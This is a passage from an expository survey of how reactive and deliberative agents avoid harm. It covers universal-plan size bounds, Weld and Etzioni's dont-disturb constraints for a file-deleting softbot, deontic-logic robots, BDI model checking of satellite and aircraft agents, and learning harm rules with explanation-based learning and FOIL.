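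Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), argued that such plans would be too big. Suppose the agent has n yes-or-no sensors and a on-off outputs. The sensors have 2ⁿ possible combinations of readings, and a plan can assign any of 2ᵃ output patterns to each, so the number of possible plans is

(2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ)

Now suppose that a circuit of g gates has to represent the plan. Each gate has two inputs and is one of 16 types. Each of the 2g + a connections can come from any of the g gates or n sensors. The number of circuits is therefore at most

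16ᵍ × (g + n)^(2g + a)

Each circuit represents at most one plan, so g has to be large enough for the circuits to outnumber the plans. For a single yes-or-no output, this takes about 60 gates for 10 sensors, 31,000 for 20 and 20 million for 30. Rounding the actions does not help because the output is already this simple. The same figures apply to a safety rule that only permits or forbids an action.

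Ginsberg's example was stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9!, or 362,880, arrangements. He added that if a baby keeps moving the blocks, a person might carry two at once or shut the baby in the bathroom. The right choice depends on many details, including whose baby it is. Despite titling his paper "Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea", Ginsberg accepted that planning ahead for all the reasonably likely situations could be practical.

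The count describes a typical plan among all possible plans, including those that assign actions with no pattern. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, replied that a universal plan stores reactions for classes of situations and trades storage space for speed. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, objected that Ginsberg had treated the sensor readings as independent. A world of N blocks has about Nᴺ states, but actual universal plans for it grow only as N³. For nine blocks, Nᴺ is about 387 million and N³ is 729. The plans are smaller because they use variables, so a rule such as "if any block x is on top of the block you need, move x to the table" covers every block that could be in the way.

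Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that Ginsberg's argument would also make vision impossible, because an arbitrary function of a picture's pixels needs an exponentially large circuit too. Vision works because pictures have structure, and so do the situations in which agents act. Chapman also answered with a program, Blockhead, which copies whatever stack of blocks is furthest to the right. It uses a circuit of 152 gates and a visual system that can place a few markers on the scene, move them and report what is under them. To copy a block, Blockhead finds another with the same letter, moves anything on top of that block to the table and adds the block to the new stack. Chapman describes it solving a problem with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and it acts correctly in all of them.

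Blockhead also answers part of Weld and Etzioni's objection. It takes the stack to be copied as an input, so a new goal requires no new rule. Chapman would not have called Blockhead reactive, since its markers give it a memory, but it counts as reactive here because it predicts nothing. The demonstration was limited in that the visual system read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation instead of from an image. Chapman also admitted that Pengi, the video-game program on which he based Blockhead, could not cope with some kinds of new situation.

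Structure can make a universal plan small, but it does not always. Jonsson and Bäckström proved in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* that, for some families of planning problems, no universal plan can be at once small, fast and certain to reach the goal whenever that is possible. "Small" and "fast" mean that the plan's size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a nested series of problem classes, does not collapse, which most complexity theorists accept.

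The proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to choose which of n statements are true so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause has three conditions, each requiring a particular statement to be true or false, and is satisfied when at least one condition holds. In the planning problem, the agent can set each statement once and mark any clause that is satisfied. The goal is to have every possible clause marked. Clauses that are not in the puzzle start out marked, so the same actions and goal work for every puzzle with n statements. There are at most 8n³ possible clauses, and no solution takes more than 8n³ + 2n steps. If a small, fast universal plan existed, following it for that many steps would solve the puzzle quickly. If such plans existed for every n, the hierarchy would collapse.

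Jonsson and Bäckström also show that a plan can succeed if the designer gives up one of the requirements. A plan of exponential size can be fast, because the agent finds its action by answering one yes-or-no question for each condition. If speed isn't required, a small program can succeed by working out a shortest plan at every step, performing the first action and starting again. This program can take the goal as an input, but it is a planner, so an agent that used it would no longer be reactive.

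Deliberation may take too long, just as a reactive agent may need too much storage. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014) proves that if one algorithm could quickly produce each next action of some plan for every solvable problem, then P = NP, meaning that every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve. This limit matters for safety when danger is close and the agent has little time to plan.

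These theorems are about agents that have to reach a goal. Avoiding harm can be much simpler. One short formula is enough to check whether the cart is still safe, however long the track is. But if harm depends on many conditions with no regular pattern, even a rule that only forbids actions can be enormous.

### Behaviours that interfere

Two behaviours can each be safe alone and dangerous together. Suppose a robot drives along a corridor with a wall 10 centimetres to either side. Let x be its distance from the centre line in centimetres and y the error in its heading in degrees. One behaviour, Recentre, brings the robot back to the line but leaves it turned. The other, Straighten, corrects the heading but leaves the robot off the line. One step of each changes the errors as follows:

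Recentre: (x, y) → (0, 2x)

Straighten: (x, y) → (2y, 0)

Either behaviour removes both errors if it runs twice in a row. From (1, 0), for example, Recentre gives (0, 2) and then (0, 0). Adding a sensible-looking rule that always corrects the larger error makes the robot alternate between the behaviours instead. From (1, 0) it recentres and reaches (0, 2). The heading error is now larger, so it straightens and reaches (4, 0). It then reaches (0, 8) and (16, 0), by which point it has hit the wall.

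The two safety proofs use different safe sets. Recentre is safe if |x| is at most 10 and |y| is at most 20. Straighten is safe only if |y| is at most 5, because it doubles |y| and turns the result into a distance from the line. At (0, 8), the robot is inside Recentre's safe set but outside Straighten's, and the rule still switches to Straighten.

A designer who checks the two behaviours and the switching rule as one system will find the error, because the single-step test fails at (0, 8). Forbidding the switch to Straighten when y is more than 5 fixes the error. Every step then keeps x within 10 and y within 20, and the robot is still reactive. Perkins and Barto ruled out the problem in another way, by designing controllers that all make progress on the same Lyapunov function.

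Checking the whole system takes far more work as behaviours are added. Ten behaviours with ten internal states each have ten billion joint states, and the check must also include every way the parts affect each other. In *Case Study 2* from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, a worker freeing a jammed robot arm tripped an electric eye. The robot arm cycled, struck the worker's arm and injected it with grease. The employer argued that nobody had needed to lock off the power, because the robot arm could not move once the gate was open and restarting it meant closing the gate and pressing several buttons, but this argument left out the electric eye.

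Deliberative agents can have the same fault. In an example from Jonsson and Bäckström, a robot has to switch on a pump and can also switch a lamp that has nothing to do with the task. It makes a new plan after every step, and each time it plans to switch the lamp and then start the pump. Every plan is correct, but the robot carries out only the first step of each, so it switches the lamp on and off forever. If it always chose a shortest plan, it would start the pump at once. More generally, choosing a shortest plan each time would reduce the number of remaining steps by one with every step, and that number would serve as a Lyapunov function.

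### Harm that appears later

In an article defending agents that do not plan, Chapman called reactive systems "inherently myopic". An agent that responds to the present seems poorly equipped to avoid harm that appears long after the act that caused it.

Suppose an agent adds acid to a tank, at most one dose a minute, until the acidity is right. Three doses are enough, but each takes ten minutes to reach the sensor. An agent without memory keeps adding acid while the reading is low. The third dose registers 12 minutes after the first was added, and by then the agent has added 12 doses. If the agent also counts the doses that have not yet registered, it can stop at three. A deliberative agent with no record of those doses would make the same mistake as the agent without memory.

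A designer who knows about the delay can include it in the state, but this can make the state much larger. If the exact timing of each dose matters, the agent has to remember ten yes-or-no decisions, which have 1,024 possible combinations. Often, though, it only needs to remember the number of doses.

Prediction does not always help with delayed harm. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead can miss dangers that a precomputed table covers, as with the cart. Prediction also needs the right information. Kim and colleagues tested learned models on a robot that was tipping an opaque bottle full of rice. One model used only camera images and simulated 16 steps at a time. It predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. The model could recognise a spill, but its images did not show whether the bottle was full. A model that also used a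 touch sensor in the gripper made that mistake only once.

Neither kind of agent can guard against a harm whose cause nobody has modelled, such as a cleaning fluid that slowly weakens a pipe. Once someone discovers the cause and adds it to a deliberative agent's model, that agent may be able to use it immediately, whereas a reactive agent needs a new rule.

### Which objections count against reaction itself

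That difference limits reactive agents, which can vary their behaviour only in ways that their designer, or the program that generated their rules, provided for. Weld and Etzioni were still wrong to suggest that every new goal or user requires new engineering. Ginsberg's objection also applies to reaction itself, but only in domains with too little structure for a compact rule. An agent that does no reasoning when it acts must store the results of earlier reasoning, and in such domains there may be too many to store.

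The effort of engineering a rule by hand for each user is an objection only to hand-written rules. *Agents That Plan*, a textbook chapter, notes that a reactive agent's rules can come from designers, learning or evolution, and a synthesis program can also generate them. Interference between behaviours is mainly a danger when people write and check the rules separately. Any agent without memory fails at the closed door, however its rules were produced, but a reactive agent may have a memory.

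The real limitations of reactive agents may hardly matter in a fenced factory cell, where the task and dangers rarely change. They matter much more for a household robot, whose owner may bring home a new pet or forbid something no designer thought of.

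## How a deliberative agent rules out harmful actions

If the owner of a deliberative household robot forbids something its designers didn't anticipate, the robot can add the prohibition to its model as a sentence and reason with it, provided the model has the concepts to express it. How much safer this makes the robot depends on how it uses the sentence.

### Plans that leave things undisturbed

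Weld and Etzioni worried about agents that do damage while carrying out an order. One of their examples is a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. Another is a softbot, or software robot, that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

Weld and Etzioni first considered some more ambitious remedies. An agent could score states of the world and look for the plan with the best score, but it might have to examine every plan to find it. Or it could prove, in a general logic of time, that each action was harmless before taking it, but such proofs can take far too long. Weld and Etzioni chose a simpler language for describing harm, which an ordinary planner could use without much computation.

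In this language, a user writes dont-disturb(C), where C is a logical sentence. To protect files, the user could write

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

where f stands for any file. The sentence in brackets is true of a file that has a tape backup or still exists on the disk. Deleting a file that has no backup would make it false.

For the exact definition, let w₀ be the state of the world at the start and wⱼ the state after the plan's jth action. Let θ be a substitution, which replaces variables with particular things, such as f with paper.tex. A sequence of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ,

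if w₀ ⊨ Cθ, then wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the sentence on its right holds in the state on its left. If a plan leaves the order of some actions open, every order it allows must pass.

If a constraint protects the privacy of a colleague's files, the agent must not expose a private file, but it need not hide one that was already public. Constraints of this kind cannot conflict with one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Ordinary constraints require a condition to hold, and no algorithm can always tell whether a set of them is consistent.

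A user can impose both dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)), which forbids the agent from changing whether P is true of anything. Weld and Etzioni write this pair as a single constraint on P(x) ∧ ¬P(x). That looks like a mistake, because P(x) ∧ ¬P(x) is never true, so every plan satisfies the constraint under their definition.

### The violation test and four repairs

The planner builds a plan by looking for actions whose effects achieve its goals. Before it adds an action, it compares each effect E with each constraint C and calculates violation(E, C), the condition under which E would make C false. Suppose that the effect is ¬P and the constraint protects P ∨ Q. Once P is false, the sentence P ∨ Q fails unless Q holds, so

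violation(¬P, P ∨ Q) = ¬Q

A result of True means that the effect is certain to break the constraint, and False means that it cannot.

Each test takes O(ec) time, where e is the number of elementary statements in the action's effects and c is the number in the constraint, written as a conjunction of "or" statements. If e is 6 and c is 50, the test takes roughly 300 comparisons, however long the plan is. The constraints can still slow the planner down, because ruling out plans sometimes forces it to search much further for one they allow.

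If the result is anything other than False, the planner has four options:

- **Disavow.** If E was already true at the start, the planner may add the action. For example, a softbot may delete a scratch file that it created itself, because the file did not exist when it received its order.
- **Confront.** Some effects occur only under a condition S. The planner may add the action if it also adds the goal of making S false beforehand. If a clean-up script deletes old files only when its purge option is on, the agent can turn the option off first.
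- **Evade.** The planner can make sure that the violation condition will be false after the action. It works out what must be true before the action for this to happen, and adds that as a goal.
- **Refuse.** Otherwise, the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach its goal.

Suppose now that a user tells the softbot to bring disk use below 90%. The planner considers the command rm paper.tex, which deletes a file and so has the effect ¬isa(paper.tex, file). The test gives

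violation(¬isa(paper.tex, file), written.to.tape(paper.tex) ∨ isa(paper.tex, file)) = ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex)

The deletion does harm if paper.tex has no tape backup, and according to the agent's model, it has none. The planner cannot disavow the effect, because the file existed at the start. It cannot confront the effect either, because rm deletes the file unconditionally. To evade the harm, the planner needs written.to.tape(paper.tex) to be true after the deletion. Deleting the file from the disk doesn't affect the tape, so a backup made beforehand is enough. The planner adds this goal, finds an action that copies the file to tape, and plans to back up paper.tex before deleting it.

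If the tape drive is broken, the planner drops the deletion and looks for space elsewhere. If every way of freeing space would destroy a file that has no backup, the agent refuses the order.

The constraint protects only what its sentence describes. For example, a softbot could free space by emptying paper.tex instead of deleting it. The sentence would stay true because the file would still exist, but the paper's text would be lost.

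### Cleaning up, and the order of priorities

Some changes do harm only if they last. For these, Weld and Etzioni added a weaker constraint, restore(C), which applies only to the final state wₙ. A plan with goal G satisfies it if, for every θ,

if w₀ ⊨ Cθ, then (wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ)

Under the constraint restore(compressed(f)), the agent may unpack old mail files to search them but must compress them again afterwards. It may leave a particular file unpacked if ordered to, since the goal then contradicts the constraint.

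The agent puts safety before its goal, and its goal before tidiness. It refuses an order that it cannot carry out without breaking a dont-disturb constraint, but it carries out an order even if it finds no way to clean up the mess afterward.

The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring any mess. It then uses the violation test to check the plan's effects against the restore constraints, and adds a clean-up goal for each thing the plan would leave out of place. Cleaning can also make a mess, such as when wiping a worktop drops crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner tests the clean-up actions too. It can then plan to sweep the floor or catch the crumbs as they fall.

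When the agent cannot achieve one clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next. This can leave an avoidable mess. If two actions would achieve the main goal and only one has irreversible effects, the first phase of planning may choose the irreversible one. Weld and Etzioni had not encountered this problem in the cases they tried, partly, they thought, because most actions in software and in kitchens are easy to undo.

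### What the safe planner takes for granted

The planner's guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The agent must have complete and correct information about the initial state, and nothing else may change the world while it acts. Each action must be instantaneous and have entirely predictable effects. Each action's description must list every fact the action changes, because the planner does not infer side effects.

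The disk-space plan shows what can go wrong otherwise. If the owner edits paper.tex between the backup and the deletion, the edits are lost. If the tape drive fails without reporting an error, the whole paper is lost. The safety proof for a reactive agent can rest on weaker assumptions, because a safe set can allow for several possible results of each action.

Weld and Etzioni subtitled their paper "a call to arms" and did not claim to have found the right way to formalize harm. They asked, among other things, when an agent should stop people from harming themselves. A dont-disturb constraint covers only the agent's own actions, but Asimov's First Law also forbids a robot to let someone come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni also wanted constraints on waste, requiring an agent to use as little of some resource as possible. The agent might have to compare every plan for reaching its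 goal to satisfy such a constraint.

### Acting only with proof of permission

The safe planner allows any action that doesn't conflict with a constraint, so it also allows harmful actions that its constraints don't cover. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) instead proposes a robot that may act only if it can prove that the action is permissible in a deontic logic that humans have chosen. Deontic logic is the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden.

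One argument for relying on proof is that a program that passes every test may still fail on the next case, whereas the conclusion of a valid proof must be true if its premises are. Under this approach, a robot should take only permissible actions and perform every action that is obligatory for it, except where obligations tie or conflict.

Their method has these steps:

1. Human supervisors choose an ethical code and write it in ordinary language. It may mix theories, for example by weighing consequences when setting painkiller doses and applying strict duties to mercy killing. A hospital's code must also classify particular procedures as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in given circumstances.
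2. Logicians translate the code into formulas.
3. They add formulas for general facts, such as how moments of time follow one another, and for local facts, such as the hospital's floor plan.
4. They program the logic's rules of inference, so that a computer can search for proofs.
5. They give the supervisors an interactive program for questioning the prover and adding reasoning of their own.

Bringsjord and colleagues want the proofs to be readable, so they choose natural deduction, which resembles the way mathematicians argue. Many automatic provers instead use resolution, a method whose proofs few people can follow.

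The simplest deontic logic has an operator ○, where ○P means that P ought to be the case. This formula does not specify who should bring P about. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore use a logic by John Horty that has formulas for saying that a particular agent ought to see to something, or that the agent does see to it.

A test of the method used an imaginary intensive care unit with two robots. R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover, and could end the life support to provide organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug, and could delay the drug to save money. The hospital has four candidate ethical codes for the robots.

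| Code | What it requires | Does the best outcome provably follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends the life support | No |
| J* | The same as J, and R2 delays the drug | No |
| O | R2 does not delay the drug | No |
| O* | The same as O, and R1 does not end the life support | Yes |

The best outcome is that neither robot does its harmful action. The prover also needs the assumption that robots fulfil their obligations, at least the particularly binding ones. Under that assumption, code J rules out the best outcome. The best outcome is possible under code O, but it can't be proved because the code does not settle what R1 will do. Both patients provably get proper care only under O*.

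Bringsjord and colleagues implemented this example. The implementation shows that a computer can compare ethical codes by their consequences, which should help supervisors choose one. It is weaker evidence that a real robot would behave well, because the robots' obedience is one of the premises.

If the prover cannot determine whether an action is permissible, the robot pauses while a team of people uses the interactive program to work out the answer. Forgetting to permit an action therefore only stops the robot, but Wooldridge's theorem-proving agent can go ahead with an action that someone forgot to prohibit.

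But stopping is safe only if nothing bad happens in the meantime. A robot that freezes while pressing on a wound may do as much harm as one that takes a wrong action. The second general condition is meant to cover duties to act, but the robot has to prove those too.

A more surprising problem arises when people fail in their own duties. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Let s mean that a surgeon named Jones performs a lifesaving operation, and t that Jones tells the patient about it beforehand. Four sentences describe the situation:

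1. ○s: Jones ought to operate.
2. ○(s → t): it ought to be that if Jones operates, Jones tells the patient.
3. ¬s → ○¬t: if Jones does not operate, Jones ought not to tell the patient.
4. ¬s: Jones does not operate.

This situation is possible, but in standard deontic logic, sentences 1 and 2 imply ○t, while sentences 3 and 4 imply ○¬t. The logic does not allow both, so the robot's premises contradict each other. Because a contradiction in this logic implies every other sentence, one surgeon's negligence could let the robot "prove" that any action is permissible. Other deontic logics can handle such cases, and Bringsjord and colleagues were adapting them for use in robots.

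They also admit that the method cannot work where people are unable to write down an ethical code. In life-or-death situations of that kind, they advise against deploying robots at all.

### Checking an agent's decisions in advance

A robot that has to prove each action permissible may have little time to find the proof. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking how the agent makes decisions before deploying it. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists then at the University of Liverpool, developed such a method with several colleagues.

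Their agents have explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, which are the goals that an agent is actively pursuing. Programmers call this a BDI design, for belief, desire and intention. The programmer also supplies plans of the form

trigger : guard ← body

A plan's trigger is an event, such as a new belief or goal. The guard lists what the agent must believe for the plan to apply, and the body lists what to do. In one plan for a car's cruise control, the agent brakes when it stops believing it is a safe distance from the car in front, unless the driver is already braking.

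Such a plan involves no prediction, and a reactive agent could follow the same rule. A BDI agent is still deliberative because it holds its beliefs as symbols, can infer new beliefs from them, and keeps trying plans until it believes it has reached its goal.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) verified an agent using a model checker that runs the agent's actual program. Whenever the agent takes in information, the checker tries each combination of inputs the researchers have allowed. These include combinations that make no physical sense, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once, so the checker does not need a model of the physical world.

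The price is a weaker guarantee. An ordinary safety property has the form

□¬bad

where □ means "at every future moment", so nothing bad ever happens. The checker instead establishes

□B¬bad

where B means "the agent believes". The agent then never believes itself to be in a bad situation, but it could be wrong.

With extra assumptions, a proof about what an agent believes can also show what will actually happen. In one example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person trapped under rubble. The checker proved that if the robot never believes it has seen anyone, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. Dennis and colleagues then assumed that the robot's sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still, and from this they could prove that the robot finds the person. If the person may move, the proof fails, because the two could keep missing each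 other.

The largest tests involved software for satellites that fly in formation. Each satellite has three thrusters, and each thruster has a spare fuel line. The proofs assume, where relevant, that the satellite's route planning works and that the other satellites answer messages.

| What the checker proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| With no faults, a satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
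| If any thruster may fail, it eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| If one thruster may fail and the spare line always fixes it, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| A leader eventually believes that four satellites have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Whenever the leader believes they are in a square, it eventually believes they have formed a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

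Dennis and colleagues could not check the repair property with all three thrusters at risk, because the problem became too big. But their checks found faults that simulations and hardware tests had missed. For instance, the agent had no suitable plan for a thruster that broke after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre.

The cruise control example combines such a check with another proof. Earlier researchers had calculated a safe following distance from the cars' speeds, braking power and reaction time, and proved that cars that keep to it never collide. Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent accelerates only when it believes it is at a safe distance. Like the reactive cart's table, the distance formula defines a safe set that someone worked out beforehand. The agent can pursue a speed limit or overtake another car, but it relies on this set to avoid crashing.

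*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, describes an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft. The researchers checked the agent against 23 properties taken from the official Rules of the Air and from expert interviews about good airmanship. One property failed at first, so they traced the error, corrected the agent and checked it again.

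Turning a rule into a property can lose part of its meaning. When two aircraft approach each other head-on, the Rules of the Air require both to turn right. Webster and colleagues represent this rule as

□(B intruder aircraft → ◇B emergency avoidance)

where ◇ means "at some point". If the agent believes that another aircraft is on a collision course, it will at some point believe that it has switched to emergency avoidance. The formula does not mention turning right, which is left to a separate route planner, and it sets no deadline. To prove that the aircraft would always keep 500 feet from an intruder, the researchers had to use a more detailed model that included distances and times.

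A robot may also make the right decision too late. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) proved that a simulated robot's decisions followed the right priorities when two people were in danger of falling into a hole. About 72% of the time, one of the two people still fell in, because the robot's first move had put the hole between them.

### Choosing the least bad plan

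Sometimes an agent has no harmless option. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, built a BDI system called Ethan to handle such cases in unmanned aircraft. In normal flight, Ethan uses plans that follow the Rules of the Air. If no plan applies, or the ones it has tried have failed, it gets new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and each concern is ranked by number, with higher numbers for graver violations. Ethan prefers the plan whose gravest possible violation ranks lowest, and if two plans tie, it compares their next gravest.

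In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft (rank 1) and the runway lights (rank 2). Turning right risks damaging the aircraft and hitting a member of staff (rank 3). Continuing straight risks hitting a manned aircraft crossing ahead (rank 4). Ethan turns left.

In another scenario, an approaching aircraft copies every evasive turn. Ethan first turns right, as the rules require, then breaks the rule by turning left, and finally returns to base. Dennis and colleagues verified four properties of this scenario. Together, these show that whenever Ethan chose a plan that violated some concern, every untried alternative violated one at least as serious. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes another check, which showed that an aircraft forced to make an emergency landing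 would use a public road only if no empty field was available.

These proofs show that the agent follows its ranking, but not whether the ranking is right. The printed code for the brake failure, for example, lists the four ranks in reverse, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting the manned aircraft. An agent running that code under the paper's selection rule would go straight ahead. A model checker would catch this error only if someone had separately stated the intended order in the property being checked. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, warns of a similar danger in a robot that scores outcomes with numbers, where a small typing error could reverse its priorities.

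Nallur also objects that Ethan's method assumes a single foreseen context and a single plan that could apply. The claim about a single plan seems mistaken, since Ethan's purpose is to choose between plans. But Dennis and colleagues admit a similar limitation on contexts, since their designer must know them all in advance and the aircraft can be in only one at a time. Ethan also doesn't account for the extent of a violation, so a plan that endangers one person ranks equally with a plan that endangers ten. The planners in these tests returned prepared answers, so the tests did not show whether a real planner could label its plans correctly.

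### Hazards as part of the problem

In these systems, the designer has usually decided beforehand which outcomes count as harmful. John Fox and Subrata Das's book *Safe and Sound* (2000) argues that an agent should reason about hazards as well as its task. Fox and Das came to the subject through their work at a cancer research institute on software for patient care, where a small error could be fatal.

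An agent that reasons only about how to achieve a goal can miss dangers in its plan. Suppose a program recommends the dose most likely to shrink a patient's tumour. The dose may be the correct treatment for the tumour, but if the patient's kidneys cannot clear the drug, it could kill the patient. An agent that also reasons about hazards would look for such dangers. It might lower the dose, or keep the dose and add a blood test before each treatment. Like the softbot that makes a backup before deleting a file, it can change the plan to remove the danger without giving up the goal.

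In *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, a summary of the book, Fox (2001) explains that he and Das wanted design tools with a formal basis strong enough to offer some guarantee of quality. They developed PROforma, a logic-based language for specifying medical agents, and software for designing and testing those agents. Fox calls logic a uniquely powerful tool for such problems. He cites its precision and the medical applications that he and Das built, but does not compare the error rates of those applications with those of other designs.

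### What reasoning adds to a table of rules

A planner's clearest advantage over a rule table is that it can accept new goals. The same constraint protects files without a backup whether the user asks the softbot to install a program or to free disk space. Designers must describe the effects of every command, but one set of descriptions serves all the goals, so they don't have to work out in advance which commands might destroy a file in pursuit of each goal.

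A planner is also easier to adapt to different ideas of harm. A user can add a sentence to protect photographs as well as documents, or remove one if they no longer care about old drafts. Each optional prohibition adds only one sentence for a planner, but can double the number of tables a reactive agent needs. This advantage disappears if the action descriptions lack a concept that the new prohibition uses, such as whether a command exposes a file to strangers.

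When the planner rejects an action, it has already calculated the reason. In the disk-space example, the violation condition is that paper.tex has no tape backup. The agent can report this, and the user can then repair the tape drive or lift the constraint. Reactive machines can also report reasons. For example, a machine with a safety gate can light a lamp marked "gate open" when it will not start. But their designers have to anticipate each reason and attach it to a rule, while a planner can produce a reason for a combination of goal and prohibition that nobody has considered.

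People can also inspect why a deliberative agent acted. Bringsjord's robot would have a proof for every action. A BDI agent can report what it believed and what it was trying to achieve, which Dennis and colleagues consider especially useful after an accident or a near miss. If the agent acted on a false belief, investigators can look for the sensor or inference that produced it. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues list transparency among the properties that a robot's ethical reasoning should have. This advantage is slight over small reactive systems. The investigators in Warsaw, for example, easily understood the rule that delayed the aircraft's spoilers. The advantage grows with the size of the rule table, because people may be able to inspect a list of a million entries and still not understand why the agent acted.

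Verification is a weaker argument for deliberation, because model checkers also work on reactive circuits. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) advises engineers to leave a system's high-level decisions to symbolic agents, such as BDI agents, so that a model checker can verify them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still gives verification as a benefit of choosing a BDI agent. Verifiability is a good reason to prefer a readable program to an opaque one.

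## Whether learned behaviour is safer when it is learned as logical rules

People can inspect a deliberative agent's rules before they switch it on, but an agent that learns will change its behaviour afterwards. The 2002 paper *Safe Learning Agents? Logic-Based Agents!* argues that such an agent should do its learning in logic, so that people can still predict and analyse its behaviour.

### The case against learning from rewards

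The paper objects that reinforcement learning relies on emergence, meaning the agent's behaviour arises from many small adjustments and nobody writes it down as a rule. It recommends two logical methods instead, explanation-based learning and inductive logic programming (ILP).

Alonso, d'Inverno and colleagues, in *Learning in multi-agent systems*, a 2001 report on a panel discussion, give fuller reasons. Their example of a reactive learner uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. In its simplest version, the agent keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the total reward that will follow. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it replaces Q(s, a) with

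Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here max picks the best action a′ available in s′, α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ sets how much weight later rewards get. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest value. A softbot trained this way might hold the value −7.2 for deleting a certain file. This makes the softbot less likely to delete the file, but the value doesn't explain why deleting it is bad, and it doesn't affect how the softbot treats files it has never dealt with.

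Alonso and colleagues object that these agents lack the knowledge they need in complex situations and cannot turn their experience into concepts. This objection is mainly about competence rather than safety. In the same report's section on social learning, they describe simple mechanisms as robust and say they take little effort to design.

Emergence does not rule out analysis. A finished Q-table is a reactive policy, so if a designer can list the states and knows what each action can lead to, the single-step test for a safe set works on it just as it does on a hand-written table.

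### Learning from one explained failure

Explanation-based learning needs a model of the domain and a single example. Suppose a softbot has no rule about backups, but its model includes the facts that rm takes a file off the disk, that a file on neither disk nor tape is lost, and that losing one of the owner's files is harmful. It deletes paper.tex, and the owner loses the paper. The softbot then learns in four steps:

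1. It proves from its model why the harm occurred. The file belonged to the owner, had no tape backup, and left the disk when the softbot ran rm.
2. It drops every detail that the proof did not use, such as the file's size and the day of the week.
3. It replaces paper.tex with a variable f, because the same proof works for any file.
4. It stores the result as a rule:

owners.file(f) ∧ ¬written.to.tape(f) → reject rm(f)

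The rule follows logically from the model, so it is as reliable as the model. The softbot has therefore learned only what its model already implied, and a careful planner could have foreseen the loss. Researchers have mostly used the method to make planners faster.

*Learning Search Control Rules with EBL* gives an example rule from a planner that shapes and polishes parts. If a part has to be polished at some step and was not polished at the start, the planner rejects rolling as a way to make it cylindrical at that step. The paper also lists two difficulties. The first is that most failed searches hit a depth limit, which leaves nothing to explain. The second is the "utility problem", in which the time spent checking stored rules can make a planner with many rules slower than one with none.

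### Learning a rule from examples

Inductive logic programming (ILP) can discover rules that the agent's model does not imply. It takes background knowledge and positive and negative examples, and searches for a logical rule that separates the positive examples from the negative ones.

| File | On tape? | Made by the softbot? | Over 1 MB? | Did the deletion do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paper.tex | No | No | No | Yes |
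| thesis.tex | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| photo.jpg | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| notes.txt | Yes | No | No | No |
| mail.txt | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| slides.pdf | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| scratch.tmp | No | Yes | No | No |

An ILP program called FOIL starts with a rule that has no conditions, and so classifies every deletion as harmful. It then adds one condition at a time until the rule covers no harmless cases. To choose each condition, the version of FOIL that Huang, Selman and Kautz describe in *Learning Declarative Control Rules for Constraint-Based Planning* usually picks the one with the highest score on the formula

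(p + 1) / (p + n + 2)

where p is the number of positive examples that the rule would cover and n the number of negative ones. Here the positive examples are the harmful deletions.

The condition "not on tape" covers three harmful deletions and one harmless one, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. "Not made by the softbot" and "over 1 MB" both score 0.5. FOIL therefore adds "not on tape", which leaves scratch.tmp as the only harmless case covered. Adding "not made by the softbot" now scores 4/5, compared with 3/4 for "over 1 MB". The finished rule is

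harmful(rm(f)) ← ¬on.tape(f) ∧ ¬made.by.softbot(f)

If the rule had missed some of the harmful deletions, FOIL would have started another rule to cover them.

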